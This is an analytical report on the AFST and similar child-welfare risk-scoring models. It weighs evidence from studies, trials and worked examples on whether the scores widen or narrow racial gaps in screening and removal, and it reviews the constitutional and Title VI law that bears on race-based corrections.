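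The adjusted figures are the same, so the researcher cannot tell from them which county the data came from. If the higher reporting rate for poor families comes from closer attention, controlling for income removes part of the unequal treatment that the researcher wants to measure. Baron and colleagues call this included variable bias. It is one reason they compared children with the same later outcome instead of the same income.

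Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues focused on publicly insured children partly to reduce differences in surveillance, since all of these families had contact with a public program when the child was born. That makes the Black and white families easier to compare, but it cannot show how much surveillance adds to the gap between publicly insured families and better-off ones. The comparison may still be uneven, because public insurance was much less common among white families, and those who had it may have been unusually troubled in ways that birth records do not capture.

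The low estimate of surveillance in *Surveillance bias in child maltreatment* covers only repeat reports, not how readily neighbors, teachers or police first report a poor family, so it also leaves open whether the gaps reflect real differences in risk.

### How both explanations can be true

The two explanations are easiest to combine if they apply to different steps. Suppose Black children are reported at 1.7 times the rate of white children, entirely because they are in more danger, and agencies are then 1.5 times as likely to remove a Black child as a white child with the same potential for maltreatment. Black children would enter foster care at about 2.5 times the white rate. Ending the unequal treatment would reduce that to 1.7 times the white rate but not close the gap.

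Black children can be in danger more often than white children even if the average reported Black child is at lower risk than the average reported white child. Suppose callers report 100 of every 1,000 Black children and 50 of every 1,000 white children, and that 15 of the reported Black children and 9 of the reported white children are in danger. Reported Black children are then at lower risk on average, 15 percent compared with 18 percent, which could happen if callers report Black families on weaker grounds. But 15 of every 1,000 Black children are both reported and in danger, compared with 9 of every 1,000 white children. Reported Black children in Michigan did have a slightly lower estimated risk than reported white children, but that does not show that Black children in the state as a whole were safer.

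This also helps reconcile the Michigan study with research that finds little racial difference after an investigation begins. *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) found that Black children are over-represented in most foster care systems mainly because agencies investigate them more often. Once an investigation had begun, investigators removed Black and white children at similar rates. But similar rates can still involve unequal treatment. If the investigated Black children are at lower average risk, as in Michigan, investigators who judged every child by risk alone would remove them less often than white children.

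### What this means for benefits and jail records

If poverty endangers children, a public benefits record is a risk factor in that it identifies families where maltreatment is more likely, even though the benefits themselves may make children safer. A family that receives food assistance could be at lower risk than an equally poor family that does not, yet the record could raise its score because it mainly distinguishes poor families from better-off ones. An agency that accepts that poverty endangers children has good reason to offer material help alongside or instead of an investigation.

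If poor families mainly attract more attention, a benefits record is a proxy for how closely a family is watched, and also for race, because Black households are more likely to have one. Suppose removal is 6 percentage points more common among households with a benefits record, with 4 points due to greater danger and 2 to closer attention. If 97 percent of Black households and 80 percent of others have such a record, it adds about 1 point to the gap in average predicted risk between the two groups. Two-thirds of that point reflects danger and one-third reflects attention, and deleting the record from the model would remove both parts.

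A jail record can likewise reflect real danger, unequal policing or both. It can also be a risk factor because a parent's absence has left the family without income or care. In Michigan, investigators removed Black children more readily than white children at the same risk. This suggests that a model that predicts removals without using race could give a jail record too much weight, even if policing were fair and the record did indicate greater danger.

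## Does a risk score widen or narrow the gap once workers use it?

A risk score affects a family only if it changes what someone decides. In Allegheny County, the screener has also heard the call and can read the family's records, and her supervisor can override the AFST's default. The racial gap in investigations therefore depends on how staff respond to the scores and how they treated families before the tool was introduced. Most of the evidence suggests that the gap narrowed somewhat after the AFST's launch, even though the scores were more racially unequal than the screeners' own decisions.

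### If the tool had decided alone

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared real screening decisions with a simulation in which the county always followed the tool, investigating every child whose score fell in a broad "high" category and no one else. The referrals date from August 2016 to May 2018 and are the same ones these Carnegie Mellon researchers used for the "mandatory" group figures cited earlier.

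The extended analysis corrects an earlier paper. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that some of the children's identification numbers contained errors and that there was a better way to exclude families with open cases. They sent new data, and the researchers ran everything again:

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
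| Workers with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main result holds in the corrected data, where the gap is 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for the workers who used it. But the tool no longer appears more accurate than the workers, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which is better. The original data also suggested that the share of children the county screened in rose by about 10 points after the launch, but that increase disappeared after the correction.

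The comparison exaggerates the difference between the tool and the workers because the simulated county investigates more families. It screens in about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while the workers screened in about 47 percent. At the stricter cutoff for "mandatory" investigation, which covers 27 percent of these children, the gap between Black and white children is only 11.7 points. If the gap changes steadily between those two cutoffs, a tool that screened in 47 percent of children would select about 54 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children, a gap of about 15.5 points. The extra investigations would then explain about 2.4 of the 10.8 points by which the simulated gap exceeds the workers' gap, or a little over a fifth. This estimate is rough, but the number of investigations seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

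Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never designed the AFST to work without people. The simulation is still a useful warning to any agency considering screening by score alone. But it cannot show whether the AFST made screening more or less equal, because that requires comparing the same screeners before and after they had the tool. In the corrected data, the screeners' gap was 7.8 points before the launch and 7.1 points after.

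### How unequal scores can lead to more equal decisions

A tool with a large racial gap in its scores can leave workers' decisions no more unequal than before, or even less so. Suppose an agency receives referrals about 100 Black children and 100 white children, and 50 of the Black children and 30 of the white children have high scores. Before workers can see the scores, they investigate 70 percent of the high-scoring Black children, 50 percent of the high-scoring white children, and 30 percent of the low-scoring children of either race. Once they see the scores, they investigate 80 percent of high-scoring children and 20 percent of low-scoring children, whatever their race.

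| Who is investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose without scores | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Staff choose with scores | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| All high-scoring children and no others | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The gap between Black and white children shrinks from 14 points to 12 when staff start using the tool, even though the tool alone would produce a larger gap than staff do with or without it. Before staff saw the scores, 10 of the 14 points came from treating high-scoring Black children differently from high-scoring white children, and this part disappears once they use the tool. The other 4 points came from more Black children having high scores. This part grows to 12 because staff now follow the scores more closely.

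The result depends on how staff made decisions before they had the scores. If they had investigated 60 percent of high-scoring Black children instead of 70 percent, the gap would have been 9 points, and using the same scores would have widened it to 12. A tool can therefore narrow the gap in one county and widen it in another where workers were already more even-handed. Screeners in Allegheny County, unlike the model, often know a child's race from the caller's description or the county's records, so it was possible for them to treat similar families unequally.

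### What changed after the launch in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this with their 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. They compared the gap before and after August 2016 with a regression of this form:

screened in = a + b × Black + c × After + d × (Black × After) + controls

Without controls, the gap fell by 3.3 percentage points after the launch, from 10.9 to 7.6, a drop of almost a third. The 95 percent margin of error on the change is about 1.4 points either way. With controls for the allegations, the type of caller, the children's ages and number, and the risk score, the gap fell from 6.4 to 3.3 points.

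To compare referrals from different years, the researchers applied Version 3 of the model to old referrals as well as new ones. The gap in screening changed most among families with high scores, as the worked example would suggest. For scores of 18 to 20, it fell from 9.2 to 3.2 points. Most of these referrals came under the high-risk protocol. The researchers think the protocol caused much of the drop, and the pattern supports this, because a general trend toward fairer screening would have had to affect high-scoring families much more than others.

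Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls both before and after the launch, racial gaps also varied less from screener to screener afterwards. Several of these screeners had very large gaps before the launch. Some of that variation must be noise, since a gap based on 20 calls can be large by chance.

The overall gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch, but some of that reduction was lost over time. Among high-scoring referrals, the reduction held. The tool also did not come close to ending unequal treatment, which the researchers measure as the screening gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. That gap was 8.8 to 10.5 points before the launch and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterwards. The study defines "potential for future maltreatment" as whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home, so any bias in removals also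 affects the measure.

Rittenhouse's two co-authors, who led the design of the AFST, disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company, which is a reason to look for other evidence. An independent evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, published by the county as Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), tracked outcomes for 17 months after the launch and also found smaller racial disparities. But it found that the tool may have made screen-outs slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged 4 to 6, and that it halted a downward trend in the share of children screened in. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the gains in accuracy among screened-in referrals were mainly for white children. The evaluation of the second version, Allegheny County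 Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), found that racial differences had generally narrowed since before the AFST but had not gone away.

In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the change is much smaller, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. They counted children rather than referrals, so a family with four children counted four times, and their data began in 2015 rather than 2010. Chance may also explain part of the difference. After allowing for the fact that siblings share a single screening decision, the margin of error on the 0.7-point change is probably around 2 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a real reduction of 2 or 3 points or with no reduction.

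### Did the gap in removals narrow too?

Before the AFST launched, neglect referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, after adjusting for the details of the referral. After the launch, that gap fell by 1.9 points. Since investigators never see the score, the AFST could affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

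The researchers used abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever their score, as a comparison group to check whether something else in the county had changed. If investigators or judges had become more even-handed, the gap should have narrowed for abuse referrals too. The gap fell by 0.1 points for abuse referrals and by about 1.8 points for neglect referrals. The difference of 1.7 points, equal to 48 percent of the earlier gap, is the researchers' preferred estimate of the tool's effect. It is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent, and the 95 percent range runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to a very slight increase. This test uses data only from 2015 onward because the county had deleted older abuse records.

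The estimated 1.7-point drop in the removal gap is also surprisingly large. About 9 percent of screened-in neglect referrals led to a removal within three months. If the tool cut the screening gap by 3.3 points and the affected families were typical, the removal gap should have shrunk by only about 0.3 points. The researchers' explanation is that the tool changed which families staff investigated within each racial group, as well as how many. High-scoring families are much more likely than others to lose a child to foster care, so this could account for more than 0.3 points, but it is hard to say whether it accounts for all 1.7. Something that affected neglect cases but not abuse cases could also have contributed. One possibility is the opioid crisis, which mostly hit white communities. The researchers control for allegations that involve drugs or alcohol, though that may not capture the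 crisis's full effect.

### Fewer Black families or more white ones

The gap can narrow because agencies investigate fewer families of color or because they investigate more white families. The advocacy group NCCPR (2019) accused Pittsburgh's defenders of claiming success by "ensnaring more white children in the system instead of fewer children of color." This criticism is serious because unnecessary investigations burden families of any race, and closing the gap by investigating more white families without good reason helps no one.

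The unadjusted figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues mostly show the opposite. After the launch, the share of referrals that staff screened in fell by 4.0 percentage points for Black referrals and by 0.7 points for white ones, a change too small to distinguish from zero. So the overall gap narrowed because staff investigated Black families less often. Between 2015 and 2019, the removal rate for neglect referrals fell by 1.4 points for Black children and rose by 0.5 points for white children, so about three quarters of the narrowing in that gap came from fewer removals of Black children.

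NCCPR's description fits the highest-scoring families better. After the launch, staff investigated more of these families of both races, and the increase was larger for white families. That larger increase was an improvement rather than a fault if the white children were in danger and screeners had been too ready to dismiss reports about them.

### Did the decisions become more accurate?

Rittenhouse and colleagues try to answer that question by counting errors. They treat a screened-out referral as a false negative if a child named in it enters foster care within six months. They count an investigation as a false positive if no child enters care within six months or, in an alternative version, if investigators substantiate none of the allegations.

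| Share of neglect referrals | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a child removed | 1.5% and 1.2% | 3.0% and 2.7% |
| Investigated, no child removed | 37.0% and 35.6% | 42.8% and 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% and 17.8% | 24.8% and 20.2% |

Every figure improved by a statistically significant amount. Over the same years, both kinds of false positive became more common among abuse referrals, so a countywide trend does not explain the improvement. The researchers conclude that the tool narrowed disparities and improved decisions for both groups.

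However, both rates appear to use all neglect referrals as the denominator, which is not how false positive and false negative rates are usually calculated. The 37 percent cannot be a share of investigations, because the great majority of investigations end without a removal. The 1.5 percent is not a false negative rate in the normal sense, which would be the share of removed children whom screeners had missed.

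An agency that investigates fewer families will have fewer unnecessary investigations even if it picks them no better than before. The share of white referrals that were investigated fell by 0.7 percentage points, and the share investigated without a removal fell by 1.5 points, which suggests better selection. For Black referrals, the same shares fell by 4.0 and only 1.6 points. About 84 percent of investigations of Black referrals had ended without a removal before the launch, so if staff had dropped 4 points' worth of investigations at random, the share investigated without a removal should have fallen by about 3.4 points. On this measure, the selection of Black families did not improve and may have got worse.

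The measure based on substantiation is more favorable. Unsubstantiated investigations of Black referrals fell by 4.6 points, more than investigations overall did. But the AFST's developers had rejected substantiation as a target because it meant little for the less severe neglect referrals that this study covers.

The false negatives have a similar problem. Removals of Black children fell over the period, so one would expect fewer missed removals even if screeners missed the same proportion as before. The best evidence of improvement is that false negatives fell mostly among high-scoring referrals of both races, where the default rule applied. However, the change also led to more investigations of high-scoring families that did not end in a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these extra investigations were probably worthwhile, since some of the families may have received help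 that made a removal unnecessary. They also say they do not know the benefits and drawbacks of an investigation, or how these differ by race.

### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

Between the launch and the end of 2017, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The software that looked up a family's history sometimes returned a zero where there should have been a record. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off, and no one at the hotline knew. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this fault to test whether screeners would follow wrong scores.

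Screeners often did not follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of those whose displayed score was right or too high. They also screened in 66 percent of all referrals that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. The screeners had information from the call and could still check the underlying records, which were correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people trained with the scores would do as well.

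Screeners did take the tool into account. They screened in about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. Among referrals that the correct score would have marked for mandatory screen-in, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent, with a slightly larger increase for white children than for Black children. Across all referrals, the screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and the study concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparity.

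That conclusion does not conflict with the larger study. The analysis covered 11,802 referrals, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points on a change in the racial gap, so it could easily have missed a real reduction of 3.3 points.

The same fault complicates any comparison of Black and white children with the same displayed score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that staff screened in Black and white children at different rates for most scores, but attributed the difference to other features of the referrals and to the faulty scores, which affected the two groups differently. If the displayed scores were too low more often for Black families, for example, screeners who noticed the danger would appear to treat them more harshly than white families with the same score. Rittenhouse and colleagues avoided this problem by recalculating every score, and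 still found a gap of about 3 points after the launch.

### What happened in randomized trials

In a before-and-after study, what looks like the effect of the tool may come from some other change. Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by randomizing access to the scores. Their trial included 4,681 children and ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random, and saw no score for the rest.

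The scores appear to have made children safer. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, though this is significant only at the 10 percent level. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, a result just significant at the usual 5 percent level. Workers did not investigate more families in the group with scores.

The trial supports only a tentative answer on race, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Without the scores, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Access to a score lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 13 points, but the estimate is imprecise. Among children with below-average scores, teams that could not see the score were 60 points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. When teams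 could see it, the rates were similar. But some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 Black children, so each child could shift the rate by about 4 points. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the lower rate of investigation led to more harm among these Black children, but they could have missed an increase in such a small group.

They also simulated the algorithm making decisions alone, in a way that fixes the problem with the Allegheny simulation. They ranked children by score and screened in the top 30 percent, the share that workers investigated. The algorithm alone would have produced larger gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income than workers with scores did, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. For Hispanic and low-income children, its gaps would also have been larger than those of workers without scores. So the Pittsburgh pattern, in which workers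 using the tool produce smaller gaps than the tool would alone, also appears when the number of investigations is the same.

The improvement in Colorado came from low-scoring Black children, while in Allegheny County it came mostly from high-scoring families. Different rules probably explain this. The Colorado teams had no default and did not investigate high-scoring children any more often when they could see the score. They may have taken a low score as reassurance about a family they would otherwise have visited. In Allegheny County, the strongest rule applied to the highest scores, and the default for low scores covered only 4 percent of referrals at first.

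Another randomized trial tested scores at a later stage, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). The trial gave supervisors a score alongside the usual case records. Supervisors who had the scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and later maltreatment referrals fell. The trial found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities. This result is reassuring, but weaker than a finding that the gap stayed the same or shrank.

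### How caseworkers talk about a score

All of these studies infer from workers' decisions how they used the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) instead transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings held during the randomized trial in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. The teams discussed 207 referrals, some with access to a score and some without.

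The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered how ambiguous the evidence was. In the other, a score of 20 led a worker to say that somebody needed to talk to the family. Otherwise, teams welcomed scores that matched their judgment and explained away those that did not. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated its past problems. Workers found mid-range scores of little use, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number." Across the referrals, scores were not significantly associated with decisions.

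If scores hardly ever change decisions, they can't widen or narrow the gap much. But Douglas County's workers looked at the score only after they had discussed the family and formed a first view. In Grimon and Mills's county, teams saw it after someone had read out the allegation and before they decided. Their notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. When they had a score, they were about 4 points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that place events in time, such as "new" or "prior". A score could influence a decision this way without anyone announcing a change of mind, and a count of reversals would miss it. The Douglas County workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

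The Douglas County study did not compare Black and white families. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined outcomes by race in 121 counties across eight states, where some agencies had adopted risk tools for use during investigations. After a county adopted one, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often. The decrease was concentrated among Black and Hispanic children and among children at relatively low risk, while the rate for white children did not change significantly. The gap between Black and white children therefore narrowed because agencies confirmed maltreatment less often for Black children, whereas in Pittsburgh it narrowed because they investigated more high-scoring white families. A confirmation is an investigator's judgment, so these figures cannot show whether the children were any safer.

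## What can agencies change, and what does the law allow?

An agency can change its model's inputs, the outcome it predicts, or its cutoffs. It can also use the scores for a different purpose or stop using a model. Dropping inputs has so far narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Separate cutoffs for Black and white families can nearly close the gap, but an American court would probably strike them down unless the agency had unusually strong evidence of its own past discrimination. A model that excludes race but has unequal effects is much safer legally, and became safer still in 2025 and 2026, when federal departments repealed their rules against unequal effects.

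### Changes that do not use race

The easiest change is to remove records from the model. When the ACLU removed the AFST's "ever in" variables, accuracy hardly fell, but the gap among large referrals shrank by less than 2 points. An agency can also add records. Erin Dalton, the Allegheny County director, told the Associated Press in 2022 that the county was considering private insurance data, which would give the model more data on middle-class and wealthy families. A mother who sees a therapist through private insurance would then have a treatment record in the data, as a mother on Medicaid already does. This could narrow the gap and reveal dangers that the model now misses, but the county would hold health records on many more families.

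Changing what the model predicts could reduce the disparity more, though the effect is harder to estimate. If officials remove Black children too readily, a model that predicts serious injury instead of removal should have a smaller racial gap. But serious injuries are rare, so the predictions would be less certain, and the model could give a low score to a child who is going hungry but has never been hurt. The agency also couldn't use AUC to tell which model was better, because the two AUCs would measure how well the models predict different outcomes.

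Scoring children separately would undo the effect of the household rule. In the earlier example of three-child families, counting only the alleged victim's score would cut the gap from 13 points to 6. The gap would shrink mainly because the agency would flag fewer than half as many families. A sibling's high score would also no longer trigger an investigation. A milder change would be to keep the rule but show screeners every child's score, so they know which child triggered it.

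### Using race to build the model

Developers can use Pope and Sydnor's method of including race when they fit the model and holding it at its average when they score families. In the jail example, this barely narrows the gap because a single record is a weak proxy for race. With fifty such records that do not overlap, it would narrow the gap by about 2.3 points.

The method's drawbacks depend on what caused the direct effect. In the jail example, the method predicts a lower removal rate for Black households with a booking than they actually had. If officials were harsher toward Black families, the lower prediction is closer to the true danger, and the model's poorer match with past removals is not a drawback. If Black children faced dangers that the records missed, the agency will overlook more Black children in danger.

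### What happens when false positive rates are equal

A more direct approach is to set a different cutoff for each race. Suppose an agency scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children, and each score carries the same risk of removal for both groups:

| Score | Later removed | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 19 | 40% | 100 | 70 |
| 18 | 30% | 110 | 80 |
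| 17 or lower | 10% | 670 | 790 |

If the agency flags everyone who scores at least 18, its false positive rate is 25 percent for Black children and 15 percent for white children. It can equalize the rates by raising the cutoff for Black children to 19:

| | Black children, cutoff 18 | Black children, cutoff 19 | White children, cutoff 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 330 | 220 | 210 |
| Flagged and later removed | 133 | 100 | 82 |
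| False positive rate | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 34% | 50% | 49% |
| Share of flagged children later removed | 40% | 45% | 39% |

The flag rate falls from 33 to 22 percent for Black children and stays at 21 percent for white children, so the gap almost disappears. The scores are still calibrated, since an 18 still means a 30 percent risk for any child, but the flag no longer is, because it now means a 45 percent risk for a Black child and a 39 percent risk for a white child. If the agency instead subtracted a point from every Black child's score and kept one cutoff, the scores would lose their calibration too. A displayed 18 would then mean a 40 percent risk for a Black child and a 30 percent risk for a white child.

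The higher cutoff removes the flag from 110 Black children, of whom 77 stay home and 33 enter foster care. The share of Black children the tool classifies correctly rises from 74 to 78 percent, because most children who score 18 stay home. An agency that considers a missed child much worse than an unnecessary visit would not consider this an improvement. Some of the 33 might still be investigated if a screener hears something worrying in the call.

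Those 33 removals may also include mistakes. If a third of the removed children were never in danger, the new cutoff misses 22 endangered children and spares 88 safe ones. The agency would need to know that share to choose a cutoff sensibly, but it cannot learn it from its own records. The agency could also equalize the rates by keeping the cutoff for Black children and lowering the one for white children. It would then investigate more families, flagging about 80 more white children who stay home.

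### Oregon's correction and withdrawal

Oregon tried to correct its scores for race. *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI* reports that the state trained its Safety at Screening Tool on hundreds of thousands of past reports, using more than 180 pieces of information about them. According to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, the state limited the tool to its own child welfare data and added a "fairness correction". Jake Sunderland, the human services department's press secretary, said in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use* (2022) that the correction was meant to offset biases in the data.

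Using only child welfare data excluded jail and benefits records, but it also made the tool more dependent on past reports and the agency's own decisions. Those can also be biased, so there was more bias to correct for.

On May 19, 2022, the agency's deputy director, Lacey Andresen, emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. The decision followed "extensive analysis" and was meant to reduce disparities in which families the state investigated (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022). Sunderland gave a more practical reason, saying the tool could not work with the state's new screening process and would "no longer be necessary". He declined to elaborate, and told Willamette Week that the decision had nothing to do with recent news coverage of biased algorithms.

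Both reasons may be true. But neither official gave a figure for the tool's racial gap, with or without the correction, so Oregon's withdrawal is weak evidence about whether such corrections work.

### Proposals concerning Māori children

In New Zealand, the debate has centered on Māori, the country's indigenous people. Before they built the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues developed a prototype there to predict whether officials would confirm that a child had been maltreated by age 5. The Associated Press reported that the government scrapped the plan after documents revealed that the head of the social development ministry strongly opposed it, writing, "These are children, not lab rats." Emily Keddell, a social work professor at Otago University, had concluded that the tool would probably flag more Māori families for investigation and add to the stigma they already faced. Barmomanesh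 and Miranda-Soberanis describe another New Zealand model that would have referred a larger share of Māori children than staff were referring at the time.

The researchers propose that developers use ethnicity while building a model, so that they can correct for it, and choose a prediction target that does not over-represent Māori children relative to their actual risk. Developers could correct for ethnicity by altering the training data, changing how they fit the model, or adjusting the finished scores. The researchers doubt that altering the data is appropriate in child welfare, because European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

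One way to change the fitting is to choose weights that minimize:

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)

If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary model. As the developer raises λ, the gap shrinks and the predictions usually match the recorded outcomes less well. Someone still has to choose λ, and so decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

Developers also need a sound way to tell whether a model over-represents a group. In one New Zealand model, Māori children made up a larger share of the highest scorers than of known maltreatment cases, but a perfectly calibrated score can produce the same pattern. In the cutoff example, Black children are 55 percent of the children later removed and 67 percent of those who score 20. A group with more high-risk children will usually make up a larger share of the top scorers than of all cases, because many cases come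 from lower scores. Comparing maltreatment rates among Māori and other children with the same score would be more informative.

New Zealand's Human Rights Act of 1993 also applies to these tools. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis note that it covers nearly all government and private organizations, including decisions they make with predictive models.

### Offering help instead of an investigation

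An agency could keep the scores but respond to a high one by offering help, such as childcare, instead of investigating. If a proxy for race raised a family's score too far, the family would get an offer it didn't need, which does much less harm than an unneeded investigation. The racial gap in scores would remain, but it would lead to a gap in offers of help rather than in investigations.

Dare and Gambrill, the county's ethics reviewers, wanted the response to a high score to be supportive and no more intrusive than child safety requires. They also applied the principle from medical screening that a program should not look for a condition unless a treatment exists. Finding more children at risk does little good if the county has no effective help to offer their families. They also warned the county not to use the AFST as an excuse to cut child protection budgets.

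A parent who is hurting a child can refuse voluntary help, so the agency would still have to investigate serious allegations, whatever the score. Using a family's records is also harder to justify when no one has reported the family. Dare and Gambrill accepted the use of records at the hotline partly because a call gives the county a reason to look at them. The county has no such call when it scores families with newborns for a program like Hello Baby, even though the aim is to offer help rather than to investigate.

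### Whether to have a model at all

The best argument for keeping a model is that workers' unaided decisions are unequal too. Someone has to decide what to do with each referral, and Dare and Gambrill point out that a model's errors matter only in comparison with the errors people would make without it. If the AFST caused the drop of about 3 points in Allegheny County's screening gap, withdrawing it could reverse that drop.

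In other places, withdrawing the model might change very little. Workers in Douglas County rarely changed a decision because of a score. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, but workers thought it gave too much weight to history and did not account for a family's current circumstances. An agency whose staff treat scores this way would lose little by dropping its model, and making the model fairer would not help much either.

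Dare and Gambrill also argue that models are more accurate than even very good professionals, and more transparent. The accuracy claim is too strong for the AFST, since the corrected Carnegie Mellon data showed no advantage for the tool alone over workers who used it. The transparency claim is more convincing. Because the AFST applies one formula to everyone, auditors could refit it and count its errors, whereas a screener's judgment can't be refitted.

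That transparency has mostly benefited researchers, not families. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that clients ask whether the county is watching them because they used public assistance, and she cannot answer. The ACLU and HRDAG found that the AFST lacks any way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. If the county's software links a mother to someone else's jail record, she may never learn that it raised her score.

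The county confirmed to the Associated Press that a technical fault made the AFST show some wrong scores for more than two years. In December 2017, the Illinois child welfare agency ended its trial of a tool called Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback because it had missed harm, not because it flagged too many families. Two young children had died within a month of each other, and the tool had rated neither as high risk. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis report that state officials blamed errors in the data.

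Dalton opposes giving parents their scores because she fears it would discourage them from seeking services. In Colorado in 2022, however, Larimer County planned to share scores with families, and Douglas County said it would do so on request. "It's their life and their history," said Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer County. A parent could not contest much with the score alone, and would also need to see the records behind it and have someone correct those that are wrong.

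Other critics think better statistics would not solve the main problem. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who worked as a therapist and placement specialist in Allegheny County, said that even a perfectly designed tool would not matter, because it is built on "very imperfect data systems". If investigations frighten safe families and foster care harms some of the children it is meant to protect, a model with no racial gap would only spread those harms more evenly across racial groups. Kath Xu, an ACLU lawyer, asked whether the tool was the best use of the county's money if screeners disagreed with it, racial gaps stayed about the same and investigations were as common as before.

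These are good reasons to investigate fewer families, but they do not show that a county should drop its model if it will still investigate as many, because it would then make the same number of intrusive decisions without the scores. Families' inability to contest a score is a problem more specific to the model, and the county could fix much of it by disclosing scores and correcting records.

### What the Constitution allows

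The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states and their counties from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that someone challenging a government policy under this guarantee must prove a discriminatory purpose, not just a racially unequal effect.

This makes a race-blind model hard to challenge. A Black parent in Pittsburgh could show that the AFST flags a larger share of Black households than of others, and that the developers knew some inputs were correlated with race. She would probably still lose, because knowing that a policy will have unequal effects is not the same as adopting it for that reason. Her case would be much stronger if she had evidence that officials chose an input in order to investigate more Black families, and leaving race out of the model would not protect the county then.

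Courts apply a much stricter test, called strict scrutiny, to a policy that explicitly adjusts for race. With the separate cutoffs in the earlier example, the agency flags a white child who scores 18 but not a Black child with the same score, solely because of race. The government must prove that the policy serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it uses race no more than necessary. In 2023, the Supreme Court applied this test in a case against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and stressed that equal protection means the same thing for people of every race. An agency therefore could not defend separate cutoffs just by saying that they help a disadvantaged group.

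Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) acknowledges that the Constitution permits governments to remedy their own past discrimination in limited circumstances, if they have identified the discrimination and narrowly tailored their response. A county would need more than a general worry about biased data. It might start by estimating how differently its own screeners had treated Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment, then show that the correction was no larger than that difference and that changes that did not use race would not have worked. The estimates for Allegheny County and Michigan are rarely precise enough to determine how large a correction should be.

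It is less clear how a court would treat a model that uses race in training but not in scoring. Such a model gives the same score to any two families with the same records, but its developers used race to set the weights. Yang and Dobbie argued in 2020 that courts should allow it because its purpose is to remove race's influence. They wrote before the 2023 decision, which made judges less likely to accept a benign purpose as a defense.

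### What changed under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, which includes child welfare agencies. The statute itself covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal departments' regulations also barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. This is called disparate-impact liability, and it does not require proof of intent.

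In a typical disparate-impact case, the agency has to justify a policy that affects one race more than another, such as a child welfare risk model. It can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the policy's purpose about as well. The ACLU's finding that the AFST could drop some records with hardly any loss of accuracy would have been useful evidence of such an alternative, although the small change in the racial gap would have weakened it.

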